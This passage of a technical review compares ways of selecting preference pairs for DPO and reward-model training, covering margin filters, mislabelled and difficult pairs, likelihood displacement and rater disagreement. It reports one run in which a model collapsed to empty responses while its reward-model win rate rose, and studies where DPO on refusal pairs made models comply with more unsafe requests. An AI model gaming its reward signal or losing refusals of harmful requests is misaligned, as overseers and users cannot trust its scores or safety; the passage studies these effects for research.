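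Qi and colleagues used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had been through only supervised fine-tuning. Before DPO, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 2.57%.

| Training data | Lowest tenth by margin | Random tenth | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92% | 16.58% | 17.84% |
| Skywork | 20.56% | 19.60% | 18.13% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41% | 17.53% | 18.44% |
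| RLHFlow | 19.85% | 18.57% | 18.74% |

Here the selected pairs match or beat the full data in every case. Their lead over random pairs is only 0.9 to 1.3 points, and a raw win rate near 18% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.3 points. No single lead is convincing, but all four favor the selected pairs, which is somewhat reassuring.

Qi and colleagues also tested Gao and colleagues' approach, which they describe as keeping pairs with large margins on which reward models are confident. When it kept 10% of the pairs, as before, it tied with random selection on SHP and did worse on the other three datasets. This was not a repeat of Gao and colleagues' experiment, which kept half of UltraFeedback, ranked by validation loss. The approach may have done poorly here because the easiest 10% of pairs are too easy.

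Scoring Skywork, selecting a tenth of its pairs and training on them took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on all of them. If training time is proportional to the number of pairs, though, training on a random tenth would take about 13 minutes.

### Why the most negative pairs help in one experiment and hurt in another

Deng and colleagues found that training on pairs with the most negative implicit margins gave win rates far below those from random pairs on all three of their datasets. Both they and Qi and colleagues ran DPO on UltraFeedback. Compared with random selection, choosing the lowest-margin pairs lowered the score of Deng and colleagues' model by 46 points but raised that of Qi and colleagues' model by about one. The two experiments differ in at least four ways, and neither team varied them one at a time, so the explanation that follows is partly inference.

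The results most likely conflict because the margins were computed with different models. Deng and colleagues trained theirs on a random sample of the dataset they then filtered, so it learned that dataset's standard for which response is better. A strongly negative margin therefore marks a label that is inconsistent with the dataset's other labels. Qi and colleagues used an existing general-purpose model, whose negative margins may just as well reflect its own mistakes or a difference between its standard and the dataset's.

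To see how much this can matter, suppose 20% of the labels in a dataset are reversed and the scoring model's mistakes are independent of the labelers'.

| Scoring model picks the better response | Reversed labels among pairs with negative margins |
|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 27% |
| 80% of the time | 50% |
| 95% of the time | 83% |

When the scoring model is more accurate, the lowest-margin pairs are worse training data because most of them have reversed labels.

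Results on HH offer some support for this explanation. Wang and colleagues ranked HH pairs using ten models trained on HH, and reward models trained on the lowest tenths scored below 50% on held-out HH pairs. Training on Qi and colleagues' lowest tenth of HH gave 70.52% accuracy on RewardBench. The tests differ, but training on mostly reversed labels should lead to poor accuracy on both. Qi and colleagues also tried scoring the Skywork pairs with Gemma and Tülu models, and accuracy stayed between 74.85% and 75.88%. Those were again general-purpose models, so the comparison provides little evidence about scoring models trained on the dataset being filtered.

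The share of pairs selected probably matters too. Deng and colleagues selected the lowest 2,000 pairs, or 3% of UltraFeedback, which should contain a higher proportion of reversed labels than the lowest 10%. Qi and colleagues' results on SHP also suggest that the share matters. The lowest 5% gave 62.83% accuracy, compared with 70.56% for the lowest 10% and 71.06% for the lowest 15%. Too little data probably doesn't explain the low accuracy at 5%, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and a third as many UltraFeedback pairs were enough to reach 73.27%. The lowest-ranked SHP pairs are probably poor data, and adding the next few percent partly makes up for them.

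Some evidence also suggests that the base model matters. As one of their baselines, Deng and colleagues selected pairs with small gaps in a score for how much the prompt helps a model predict the response. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, training on 6,000 such pairs beat training on random ones by 5.5 points on UltraFeedback and by 3.4 points on a variant with responses sampled from the model itself. With the version that had only supervised fine-tuning, the differences were +1.6 and −0.5. A better-trained model may benefit more from subtle comparisons. But Qi and colleagues also got their gains with a model that had only supervised fine-tuning, so the base model doesn't explain the conflict well.

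Label quality could explain why Qi and colleagues' largest reward-model gain came on the Skywork data, which had gone through strict quality control. With fewer reversed labels, more of the low-margin pairs should be hard pairs. But label quality can't explain the opposite results on UltraFeedback, because both teams used the same source of labels.

The benchmark is an even less likely explanation for the conflict. Both teams used the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, but with different judges and reference answers. Qi and colleagues used stronger reference answers, so all of their trained models scored between about 16% and 21%, which narrows the differences between them. That could shrink a 46-point loss, but it would be very unlikely to turn it into a gain.

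### Clear to the judge, not yet learned by the model

Huang and colleagues avoid some of this by combining the two kinds of margin. They start from the algebra behind DPO, which implies that a fully trained model's implicit margin on a pair equals the true reward difference. The distance between the two therefore measures how much the model still has to learn from the pair.

With a reward model in place of the true reward, the simplest version of this score is the external margin minus the implicit margin, both signed. It has the same weakness as Qi and colleagues' ranking. A confident mistake by the reward model produces a big external margin, and if the language model knows better, its negative implicit margin makes the score even bigger. Huang and colleagues' "alignment potential" therefore uses absolute values:

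$$M_{AP} = |m_{\text{ext}}| - |m_{\text{imp}}|$$

The table applies both scores to their three examples, with the signs restored for the implicit margins.

| Pair | External margin | Implicit margin | Signed difference | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabasco and hot sauce | 6.9 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Taking turns at a story | 0.7 | −0.8 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| *Zulu Dawn*, wrong label | 6.2 | −5.5 | 11.7 | 0.7 |

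The mislabelled *Zulu Dawn* pair has a signed score nearly seven times the dataset's average. All three pairs have an alignment potential below the average of about 1.3. The model has already learned the Tabasco pair, and the story pair offers little to learn. A pair with an external margin of 6 and an implicit margin of zero would score 6.

Huang and colleagues checked the labels by sampling pairs from the top 10% under each score and having GPT-4 compare the responses. GPT-4's choices matched the reward model's notably more often on the pairs with high alignment potential.

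In their main selection test, they used alignment potential to choose 40% of the pairs in each of two datasets. Each dataset had about 60,000 pairs, made from a model's own responses to UltraFeedback prompts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. Compared with training on a random 40%, selecting by alignment potential raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points.

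Selecting only for large external margins also beat random selection, as did selecting only for small absolute implicit margins. The second result supports choosing small-margin pairs more clearly than Qi and colleagues' experiments do, because using the absolute value excludes pairs with strongly contradicted labels.

In another test, the models wrote new prompts, responded to them and trained on 10,000 of the resulting pairs, in addition to 10,000 they already had. For Llama with SimPO, choosing the new pairs by alignment potential gave a length-controlled win rate of 43.76%, compared with 41.12% for choosing them by external margin and 35.75% for adding 10,000 pairs from ordinary UltraFeedback prompts instead. The lead over ordinary prompts was much smaller in the other three combinations of model and training method, at 0.15 points for Llama with DPO, 0.4 for Gemma with SimPO and 1.3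 for Gemma with DPO. When Huang and colleagues selected the pairs first and then rewrote their prompts, ordinary UltraFeedback prompts did slightly better in three of the four combinations.

The theory behind the score is less reassuring. Huang and colleagues prove that always training on the pair with the largest gap between true and implicit margins takes less than half as many steps as training on random pairs. With 10 possible responses to a prompt, for example, halving the expected squared error takes about seven steps with random pairs and about three with largest-gap pairs. But the proof assumes exact rewards and noise-free preference probabilities, and it covers a version of the score that doesn't take the absolute value of each margin separately. The *Zulu Dawn* pair would rank near the top under that version.

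The practical version also needs tuning. Huang and colleagues rescale both margins by their standard deviations and multiply the implicit margin by a constant, which they set to 1 for one dataset and 2.5 for others. Using the absolute external margin is also risky on datasets with human labels, where the reward model can strongly contradict the label. Combining a signed external margin with an absolute implicit one seems safer there, but Huang and colleagues didn't test that combination.

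### The quality of the chosen response

Filtering by margin also changes how good the chosen responses are. On UltraFeedback's scale of 1 to 10, a pair with a rating gap of 6 must have a chosen response rated at least 7, while a pair with no gap can consist of two 3s. If a wide-margin subset does better, it could be because its chosen responses are better.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, separated the two. They scored several responses per UltraFeedback prompt with a large Skywork reward model and built six datasets from them. Two comparisons change only the rejected responses. The table lists the datasets by the average score of the chosen response.

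| Average chosen score | Average gap | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

The win rate drops consistently as the score of the chosen responses drops. When the chosen responses are identical, widening the score gap between them and the rejected responses adds 0.8 to 1.4 points. A dataset with good chosen responses and narrow gaps beats one with worse chosen responses and wide gaps by 4 points.

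They found the same asymmetry with pairs built from five quality tiers. When the rejected response was the worst available, raising the chosen response from the second-lowest tier to the best increased the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Varying the rejected response across the other tiers, with the best one always chosen, changed the win rate by only 2.9 points.

Their explanation comes from the model that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of the two, that model is proportional to

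$$\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

DPO can't do much to promote good responses that are never among the chosen ones. Using worse rejected responses changes the ratio mostly where $\pi_w$ is already small, so it has little effect on the model's output.

Gaps can still matter. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt from a model and picked seven by reward: the lowest, the highest, and those nearest the mean and one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings. The table gives length-controlled win rates for Llama 3 8B Instruct when the chosen response is two standard deviations above the mean.

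| Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of the 200 | 42.63% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 48.18% |
| One below | 47.73% |
| At the mean | 47.81% |
| One above | 34.63% |

Halving the gap from four standard deviations to two makes almost no difference, but halving it again to one lowers performance by 13 points. The widest gap also does worse, and Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting because that data gave the lowest training loss. The two papers' results are consistent if widening the gap helps only up to some threshold and most of Pan and colleagues' gaps were already past it. That is a guess, since the two teams used different reward models and units.

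The quality of the chosen response also matters in these experiments. With the gap fixed at two standard deviations, the win rate rises from 38.79% to 47.81% as the chosen response moves from the mean to two standard deviations above it. Training on near ties brought little or no improvement, but none of the 21 pairings left the model worse than before DPO.

Some of the advantage of wide rating gaps on UltraFeedback therefore probably comes from the quality of the chosen responses. The effect on Qi and colleagues' results is less clear, because a pair can have a low implicit margin whether both responses are excellent or both are poor.

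### How much data there is to choose from

Research on ordinary classifiers suggests that the right choice also depends on the size of the dataset. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analysed a perceptron, a simple classifier, trained on labels from another perceptron, the teacher. Easy examples lie far from the teacher's decision boundary and hard ones lie close to it. Keeping the easy examples works better when the initial dataset is small, and keeping the hard ones works better when it is large. Easy examples are enough to place the boundary roughly, but after that more of them are redundant, and only hard examples refine it.

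Pukdee and colleagues found a similar pattern in synthetic preference data, where wide margins helped most when pairs were scarce. The pattern is hard to see in real preference data. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on low-margin pairs outperformed those trained on the full data only on SHP, their largest dataset with 385,000 pairs, which is consistent with this pattern. But in Deng and colleagues' experiments, pairs with near-zero margins did worse than random pairs on all three datasets, including the two larger ones.

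One likely reason is that the perceptron's teacher labels every example correctly, however close it is to the boundary, whereas small-margin preference pairs have the least reliable labels in the dataset. The perceptron result therefore supports keeping hard pairs in a large dataset only if someone has checked their labels.

### Random selection as the baseline

A selection rule is worth the extra computation only if it works better than picking pairs at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for online DPO, in which a model generates new responses during training and a judge labels them. Its active method picks the prompts to which the model's responses are least predictable, then picks the pairs with the largest absolute implicit margins. The comparison therefore tests whether implicit margins are worth computing, but it doesn't test choosing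 small-margin pairs.

They ran each method three times on each of 27 combinations of task, judge and model, and random selection had the higher average win rate in 17. For example, on UltraFeedback prompts with GPT-5 as the judge, random selection won 54.7% of comparisons with the starting model, and the active method won 49.0%. Each round of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active method and 9 seconds with random selection.

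Active selection did prevent some failures. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on harmlessness prompts with random pairs, its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, its accuracy changed by less than half a point. But on UltraFeedback, a Llama model lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random pairs.

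Win rates don't always reveal such a collapse. In one Gemma run, the model eventually gave empty responses to all 16 sampled prompts, while its win rate according to the reward model it trained on rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on models of at most 7 billion parameters, so a rule that selects small-margin pairs could still do better.

*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) tests small margins more directly, though outside preference learning. It compares random selection with uncertainty sampling, which labels the examples closest to a classifier's current decision boundary. The classifiers were logistic regressions on three small tabular datasets about tumours, banknotes and telescope signals. Each method started with 20 labels and chose 100 more, and Uy repeated every comparison 100 times.

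With correct labels, uncertainty sampling raised average accuracy over the learning curve by 1.1 to 1.8 points. Uy then added label errors at rates of up to 30%, either at random or concentrated on difficult examples. On the tumour data, concentrated errors reduced the advantage by about a point more than random errors did at most of the error rates. The other two datasets showed no clear difference between the two kinds of error. The average advantage never fell below zero on any of the three datasets.

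Uy also compared training sets with about the same share of wrong labels to test whether errors near the boundary do more harm than errors elsewhere. There was no sign that they do, and in two comparisons on the telescope data they did significantly less harm. If preference data behaves similarly, the risk in selecting close pairs comes from how many of them are mislabeled.

That number depends on whether the selection rule uses the label. Uncertainty sampling picks examples before anyone labels them, and Uy kept the chance of an error below 45% for every example, so most labels were right even among the hardest examples. A signed margin already contains the label, so selecting the pairs with the lowest signed margins can produce a training set in which most labels are wrong, even if only a fifth of the labels in the full dataset are wrong.

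## Whether difficult pairs are mislabelled or too hard for the model

Gao and colleagues argue that many correctly labelled pairs still make a model worse. They call a pair difficult if its validation loss is high. They think that difficult pairs do harm because they exceed the model's capacity, and that a larger model could therefore learn from them.

How a developer should handle a difficult pair depends on why it is difficult. A wrong label needs correcting, whatever the model. If the problem is the model's capacity, a pair that a 3-billion-parameter model should skip may be worth keeping for a larger one. If the DPO loss handles the pair badly, the model might learn from it with a different loss.

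### A stable order of learning

Gao and colleagues trained four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters ten times each, on different random subsets of the training data. For each of 300 UltraFeedback test pairs, they measured the learned step, which is the training step after which the pair's implicit margin stays above 0.4. Learned steps ranged from 1 to 948, and pairs that were learned early in one run tended to be learned early in the others, even across models. They conclude that some pairs are inherently harder than others.

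The stable order across runs is good evidence that validation loss measures a real property of a pair. That property could be a subtle difference between the two responses or a labelling mistake, because pairs with reversed labels would also be learned late in every run.

### Dropping the hardest half

The main experiment covers four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two datasets, UltraFeedback and Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a smaller set of about 7,000 pairs known for its quality. Gao and colleagues trained each model separately on all the pairs in random order, all the pairs from easiest to hardest, and only the easiest pairs in random order. The easiest pairs were half of UltraFeedback and 60% of the Argilla set.

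In the sorted runs, the win rate fell once training reached the difficult pairs. The easy pairs worked about equally well sorted or shuffled, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones. On UltraFeedback, including the difficult pairs lowered the models' win rate by 9.4 points overall, with ArmoRM as the judge.

Selective DPO builds on this result by training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, in order of difficulty. The table compares it with ordinary DPO trained on all the pairs.

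| Model and method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 25.3% | 24.9% |

The gain of 9 to 16 points that Gao and colleagues highlight is in raw win rate. Adjusted for length, it is 7 to 12 points, and they acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to produce longer responses. They also took the DPO results from an earlier paper, so some of the gain may come from different training settings. This problem doesn't affect the 9.4-point figure, because they used the same settings for every ordering and had tuned the learning rate for random ordering.

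The filter lowered scores on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems. Mistral scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues give two reasons: maths pairs are often difficult, so the filter removes them, and the model often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the test's scoring rule rejects. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's score to 28.6%. The other three models scored 0.8 to 6.1 points lower with Selective DPO than with ordinary DPO.

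### What flipping the labels can rule out

To test whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled, Gao and colleagues sorted the Argilla pairs by validation loss, reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, and trained Mistral 7B on the result. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so the researchers concluded that label noise is not the primary cause of the drop.

The test can't support that conclusion. If 30% of the labels in the hardest part are wrong, reversing all of them corrects that 30% but makes the other 70% wrong. If the rest of the dataset is clean, the overall share of wrong labels rises from 12% to 28%, so the model should do worse after the reversal even if wrong labels caused all of the original harm. Reversing labels helps only when more than half are wrong, as seems true of the bottom fifth of HH, where Wang and colleagues' reversal worked.

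The choice of dataset also weakens the test. Gao and colleagues flipped the labels on the cleaner dataset, with one model. Difficult pairs did more harm on UltraFeedback, and they connect this to known labelling errors in that dataset.

Their own examples suggest a mixture. They print three Argilla pairs from each of three points in Mistral's ranking:

- In the easiest pairs, the rejected response is full of giggling and stage directions, and the chosen one just answers.
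- Around the 60% mark, where performance starts to decline, the labels are right but the tasks are demanding. One asks for a sum with a 15-digit number and another for a translation from Japanese into Filipino.
- At the very end, a prompt asks for punctuation in a short line about a ferry trip. The rejected response supplies it. The chosen response supplies it too, then adds a long description of the Alaskan coast that nobody asked for.

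Gao and colleagues describe the hardest pairs as likely to be mislabelled, unusual in style or conceptually complex. Nine pairs are too few to show how large each group is. But if reversed labels cluster at the top of the difficulty ranking, with correctly labelled hard pairs below them, flipping the whole hardest 40% would fix the reversed labels but also reverse the correct ones. Flipping, say, the hardest 5% and then the next 5% would show where the majority changes from mislabelled to correctly labelled.

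Other evidence suggests that obvious errors explain only part of the harm. Difficult pairs tended to have more negative ArmoRM margins, but the margins of easy, medium and difficult pairs overlapped heavily. Gao and colleagues also tried reversing only the UltraFeedback labels that ArmoRM identified as wrong, which is a fairer test than reversing every label. This raised length-controlled win rates by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. Label smoothing, which treated each label as 60% likely to be correct, changed win rates by +0.1 points for Mistral and −0.5 for Llama. But ArmoRM will have missed some wrong labels and reversed some correct ones, so errors could do more damage than these small gains suggest.

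A better test would check the labels first. The hardest 40% of the Argilla set is only about 2,800 pairs, few enough for several careful people to judge each one without seeing the original label. A developer could then train the same model on the easy pairs plus one of four additions of equal size:

1. difficult pairs whose labels the raters confirmed
2. a random sample of difficult pairs with their original labels
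3. the same sample with corrected labels
4. more easy pairs

Wrong labels can't be the whole cause if difficult pairs with confirmed labels still lower the win rate, but they probably are if correcting the labels removes the harm.

Wibisono and colleagues come closest to meeting the first condition, using a reward-model oracle. They found that easy pairs worked better than hard ones, especially in small models, which favours the capacity explanation. But easy pairs could work better even if hard pairs did no damage.

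### Larger models and harder pairs

To test whether difficult pairs exceed a model's capacity, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla pairs in order of difficulty, with ten runs per size. They fitted a parabola to the win rates judged by ArmoRM and took its peak as the best share of the data to use. The peak was at 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. In a separate test, a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with a 3-billion-parameter model's difficulty ranking than with its own.

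This fits the capacity explanation, but wrong labels could produce the same trend, because each model also ranks the pairs itself. Suppose 15% of the labels are reversed. If a stronger model ranks all of those pairs as the hardest, training starts to suffer when it goes beyond the easiest 85% of the data. A weaker model might mix them with correctly labelled hard pairs and spread them evenly over the last 40% of its ranking, so the harm begins at 60%. The best share of data to train on then rises from 60% to 85% with the stronger model, even though neither model has trouble learning correct pairs. Flipping the labels on the weaker model's hardest 40% would also fail, since only 37.5% of them are wrong.

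The number of training steps is another possible cause, because using a larger share of the data means training for longer. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports that DPO helps up to a point that depends on the task and then hurts. The developers used 150,000 pairs for their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 200,000 for the 32-billion one. But they used 260,000 for another 7-billion-parameter model, so model size is not the only factor.

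The capacity and label explanations imply different results for larger models. If capacity is the limit, the best share of pairs to keep should continue rising toward 100% as models grow. If Gao and colleagues' trend rose by the same amount with each doubling of model size, it would reach 100% at around 70 billion parameters, although three points from one model family are a poor basis for a forecast. If wrong labels are the limit, the best share should level off at roughly the share of labels that are correct.

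The nearest experiment above 14 billion parameters tests almost the reverse of a margin filter. Yu, Yuan and colleagues, in *R.I.P* (2025), drop prompts whose rejected response is poor or whose reward gap is wide, treating both as signs of a bad prompt. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, their method raised the Arena-Hard score from 67.5 to 82.9, which suggests that a large model can do well without wide-gap pairs. However, an 8-billion-parameter Llama also improved under the same rule, so the result is little evidence that larger models need harder data. It also doesn't show how a 70-billion-parameter model would perform if trained without the pairs it finds difficult.

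There is better evidence that a pair's usefulness varies between models in general. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, selected UltraFeedback pairs separately for five models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. The selections overlapped more within a model family than between families. They also trained models on only the dropped pairs. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B beat its supervised fine-tuned starting point in 64% of comparisons on UltraFeedback prompts, compared with 78% for the full data and 84% for the selected pairs. If most of the dropped pairs had reversed labels, the 64% win rate should have been below 50%. But their rule drops pairs at both extremes, including some of the easiest, so the result is weaker evidence about the difficult ones.

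Limited capacity also doesn't explain why a difficult pair would harm the model rather than just fail to help it. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) used GRPO to train models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on reasoning problems. Training on only the easier problems matched training on the full dataset, so the hard ones wasted computation but didn't lower the final score. When all of a model's responses to a problem fail, GRPO gives them the same reward, so it has nothing to reinforce. DPO, however, keeps updating the model on a pair while the margin is small, and the model may lower the loss in an unintended way.

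### When both responses lose probability

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the chosen response becomes less likely even though the DPO loss falls. The lost probability has to go to other responses. If those are about as good as the chosen one, the effect is benign.

Their simplest experiment uses a single training prompt, which asks the model to say in one word whether it agrees with a statement. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

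An invented example shows how this can happen. A language model's last layer gives every word a vector and scores the word by its dot product with the model's internal state $h$. Let the vectors be $(2,1)$ for "No", $(2,-1)$ for "Never" and $(-2,2)$ for "Yes". The first coordinate separates the negative answers from the positive one. Training pushes $h$ in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is $(0,2)$. The first coordinate cancels, so the update does not favour negative answers.

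| Internal state $h$ | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| (1, 2) | 87% | 2% | 12% |
| (1, 5) | 27% | under 0.1% | 73% |

"No" gains on "Never" at every stage, so the DPO loss keeps falling while the model's answer changes to "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen response, giving $H_w$, and of the rejected one, giving $H_l$. Their similarity score, called CHES, is

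$$\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

One experiment trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five points in the CHES ranking. The chosen responses lost more probability as the score rose, and gained probability at the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the loss. A filter based on how similar the two texts look could therefore miss the pairs that cause it.

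In safety training, the effect made models refuse fewer unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues had two models each write two responses per unsafe request, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and trained the models on the resulting pairs with DPO. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so they used a reward model to choose the preferred one. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

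Wrong labels can't explain the loss of refusals, because the results were similar when Razin and colleagues chose randomly between two refusals. Limited model capacity isn't needed to explain it either, since displacement occurs even with one prompt and one-word answers. The larger model also lost more refusals than the smaller one, although the two models come from different families.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss that directly rewards the model for producing the chosen response also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less.

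Displacement is a less certain explanation for the harm in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO usually improves general instruction following, so displacement is probably often benign there. A pair of differently worded refusals is also an extreme case, because the most important feature of both responses is that they refuse.

### Whether the harm belongs to the pair or the loss

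When a reward model trains on two similar refusals, lowering the score of one doesn't make a harmful response more probable, because the scores don't have to add up to one. This harm comes from using the pair with a particular loss, so a CHES filter designed for DPO has no obvious use in reward-model training.

Changing the loss can reduce displacement without removing any pairs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces DPO's penalty for drifting from the original model. Such penalties apply a function $f$ to the ratio $t$ of a response's new probability to its original one. The paper proves that avoiding displacement requires an $f$ whose minimum is at $t = 1$ or higher, whereas the minimum of DPO's usual function, $t\log t$, is at about 0.37. The replacement, SquaredPO, reduced displacement and degraded less under long training, mostly in tests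 with one model and one dataset. On standard benchmarks it was only competitive with DPO, which suggests that displacement had not been lowering DPO's scores much there.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps DPO for most pairs and uses another method, ComPO, for pairs whose responses have similar probabilities under the reference model. ComPO makes well over a thousand small random changes to the weights of the last layer. It checks whether each change makes the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, then combines the results into a single update. A change that makes both less likely fails this check, whereas DPO could accept it.

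Dropping the close UltraFeedback pairs barely affected ordinary DPO, changing length-controlled win rates by 0.3 points or less for four models. Applying ComPO to just 100 of those pairs then added 1.1 to 2.9 points. These gains are probably somewhat overstated. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the reported 26.2% is the best of five runs. The average was 25.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.9, compared with 23.9% for the filtered model before ComPO. ComPO would also need to be run on ordinary pairs to show that the gains came from the close pairs and not the extra training.

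Filtering barely changed the final result. For the same Mistral model, with more random changes per step, ComPO reached 27.0% after DPO on all the pairs and 27.1% after DPO on the filtered ones, so the close pairs had done no lasting harm under DPO. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* found that plain DPO learned slowly from difficult pairs and separated their responses poorly, but it also argues for changing how models train on them.

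Gao and colleagues gained 9.4 points by dropping difficult pairs. None of these changes to the loss comes close to that gain, but neither new method was tested on the pairs they dropped. A combination of wrong labels and limited model capacity more likely explains most of the gain, and their experiments can't separate the two.

| Explanation | Flipping the hardest labels | Increasing model size | Changing the loss |
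|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Helps only if most are wrong | Best share of data rises, then levels off | Helps if the loss allows for errors |
| Limited capacity | Doesn't help | Best share rises toward 100% | Little effect |
| Unsuitable loss | Doesn't help | No clear prediction | Reduces harm with every pair kept |
| **Observed** | No help for the hardest 40%; up to 0.9 points when ArmoRM chose the labels | 64% at 3 billion parameters, 81% at 14 billion; unknown above that | Little from label smoothing; less displacement with SquaredPO; 1.1 to 2.9 points from ComPO |

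## Pairs on which people disagree

For some difficult pairs, no single label is right for everyone because people want different things. Asking whether such a pair is mislabelled assumes that it has a correct label.

A pair on which people disagree can look the same as a pair of near-equal responses. Suppose four raters score one pair −1, −1, 1 and 1 on NVIDIA's scale, where 1 means slightly better and 3 means much better, and score another pair −3, −3, 3 and 3. Both pairs average zero. It hardly matters which response a model learns to give on the first pair, but on the second, either choice gives half the raters an answer they consider much worse. The standard deviation of the scores is 1 on the first pair and 3 on the second, but a developer who keeps only the average loses this difference.

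Two responses with a score difference of zero can also differ slightly in a way that most people notice. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters scored each HelpSteer2 response for helpfulness and also compared the responses directly. Raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

### Why raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences*, the main study of these disputes, by Zhang and colleagues, classed 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs as divisive. Strong preferences on both sides were rarer, occurring in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, so most of MultiPref's divisive pairs lack them.

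The team read samples of divisive pairs from both datasets and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. The table shows the share of sampled pairs each cause applied to.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Told to pretend to be a database server, one response introduces itself and the other prints a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | The 356-word and 53-word answers about necklaces | 38% | 44% |
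| Format | A numbered list or headings for comparing two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | Whether to describe ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | A garbled sum that one response declines to work out | 4% | 4% |
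| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a loaded question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | A wrong algorithm for a number theory problem | 14% | 24% |

The columns sum to 161% and 162% because many disagreements have more than one cause. The HelpSteer2 sample has no safety disputes, probably because NVIDIA asked its raters to flag unsafe content, whereas MultiPref includes prompts from the harmlessness part of HH. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence over 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than rater error.

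The method probably overstates the role of taste. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a researcher looking for a reason can find one even when a rater clicked at random. Three of the researchers separately classified another 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately.

The number of disputed pairs doesn't show whether raters have different preferences or make mistakes, either. If everyone had the same preferences but 12% of votes were mistakes, four raters would still disagree on 40% of pairs, ignoring ties. That is about the share of divisive pairs in MultiPref.

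Comparing groups of people gives better evidence of real differences. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of responses to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in the US and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Models trained on women's ratings also produced less toxic text than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random rating mistakes are unlikely to produce a gap like that. But agreement was also low among women and among men, so gender explains only a small part of the disagreement.

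### Reward models that predict disagreement

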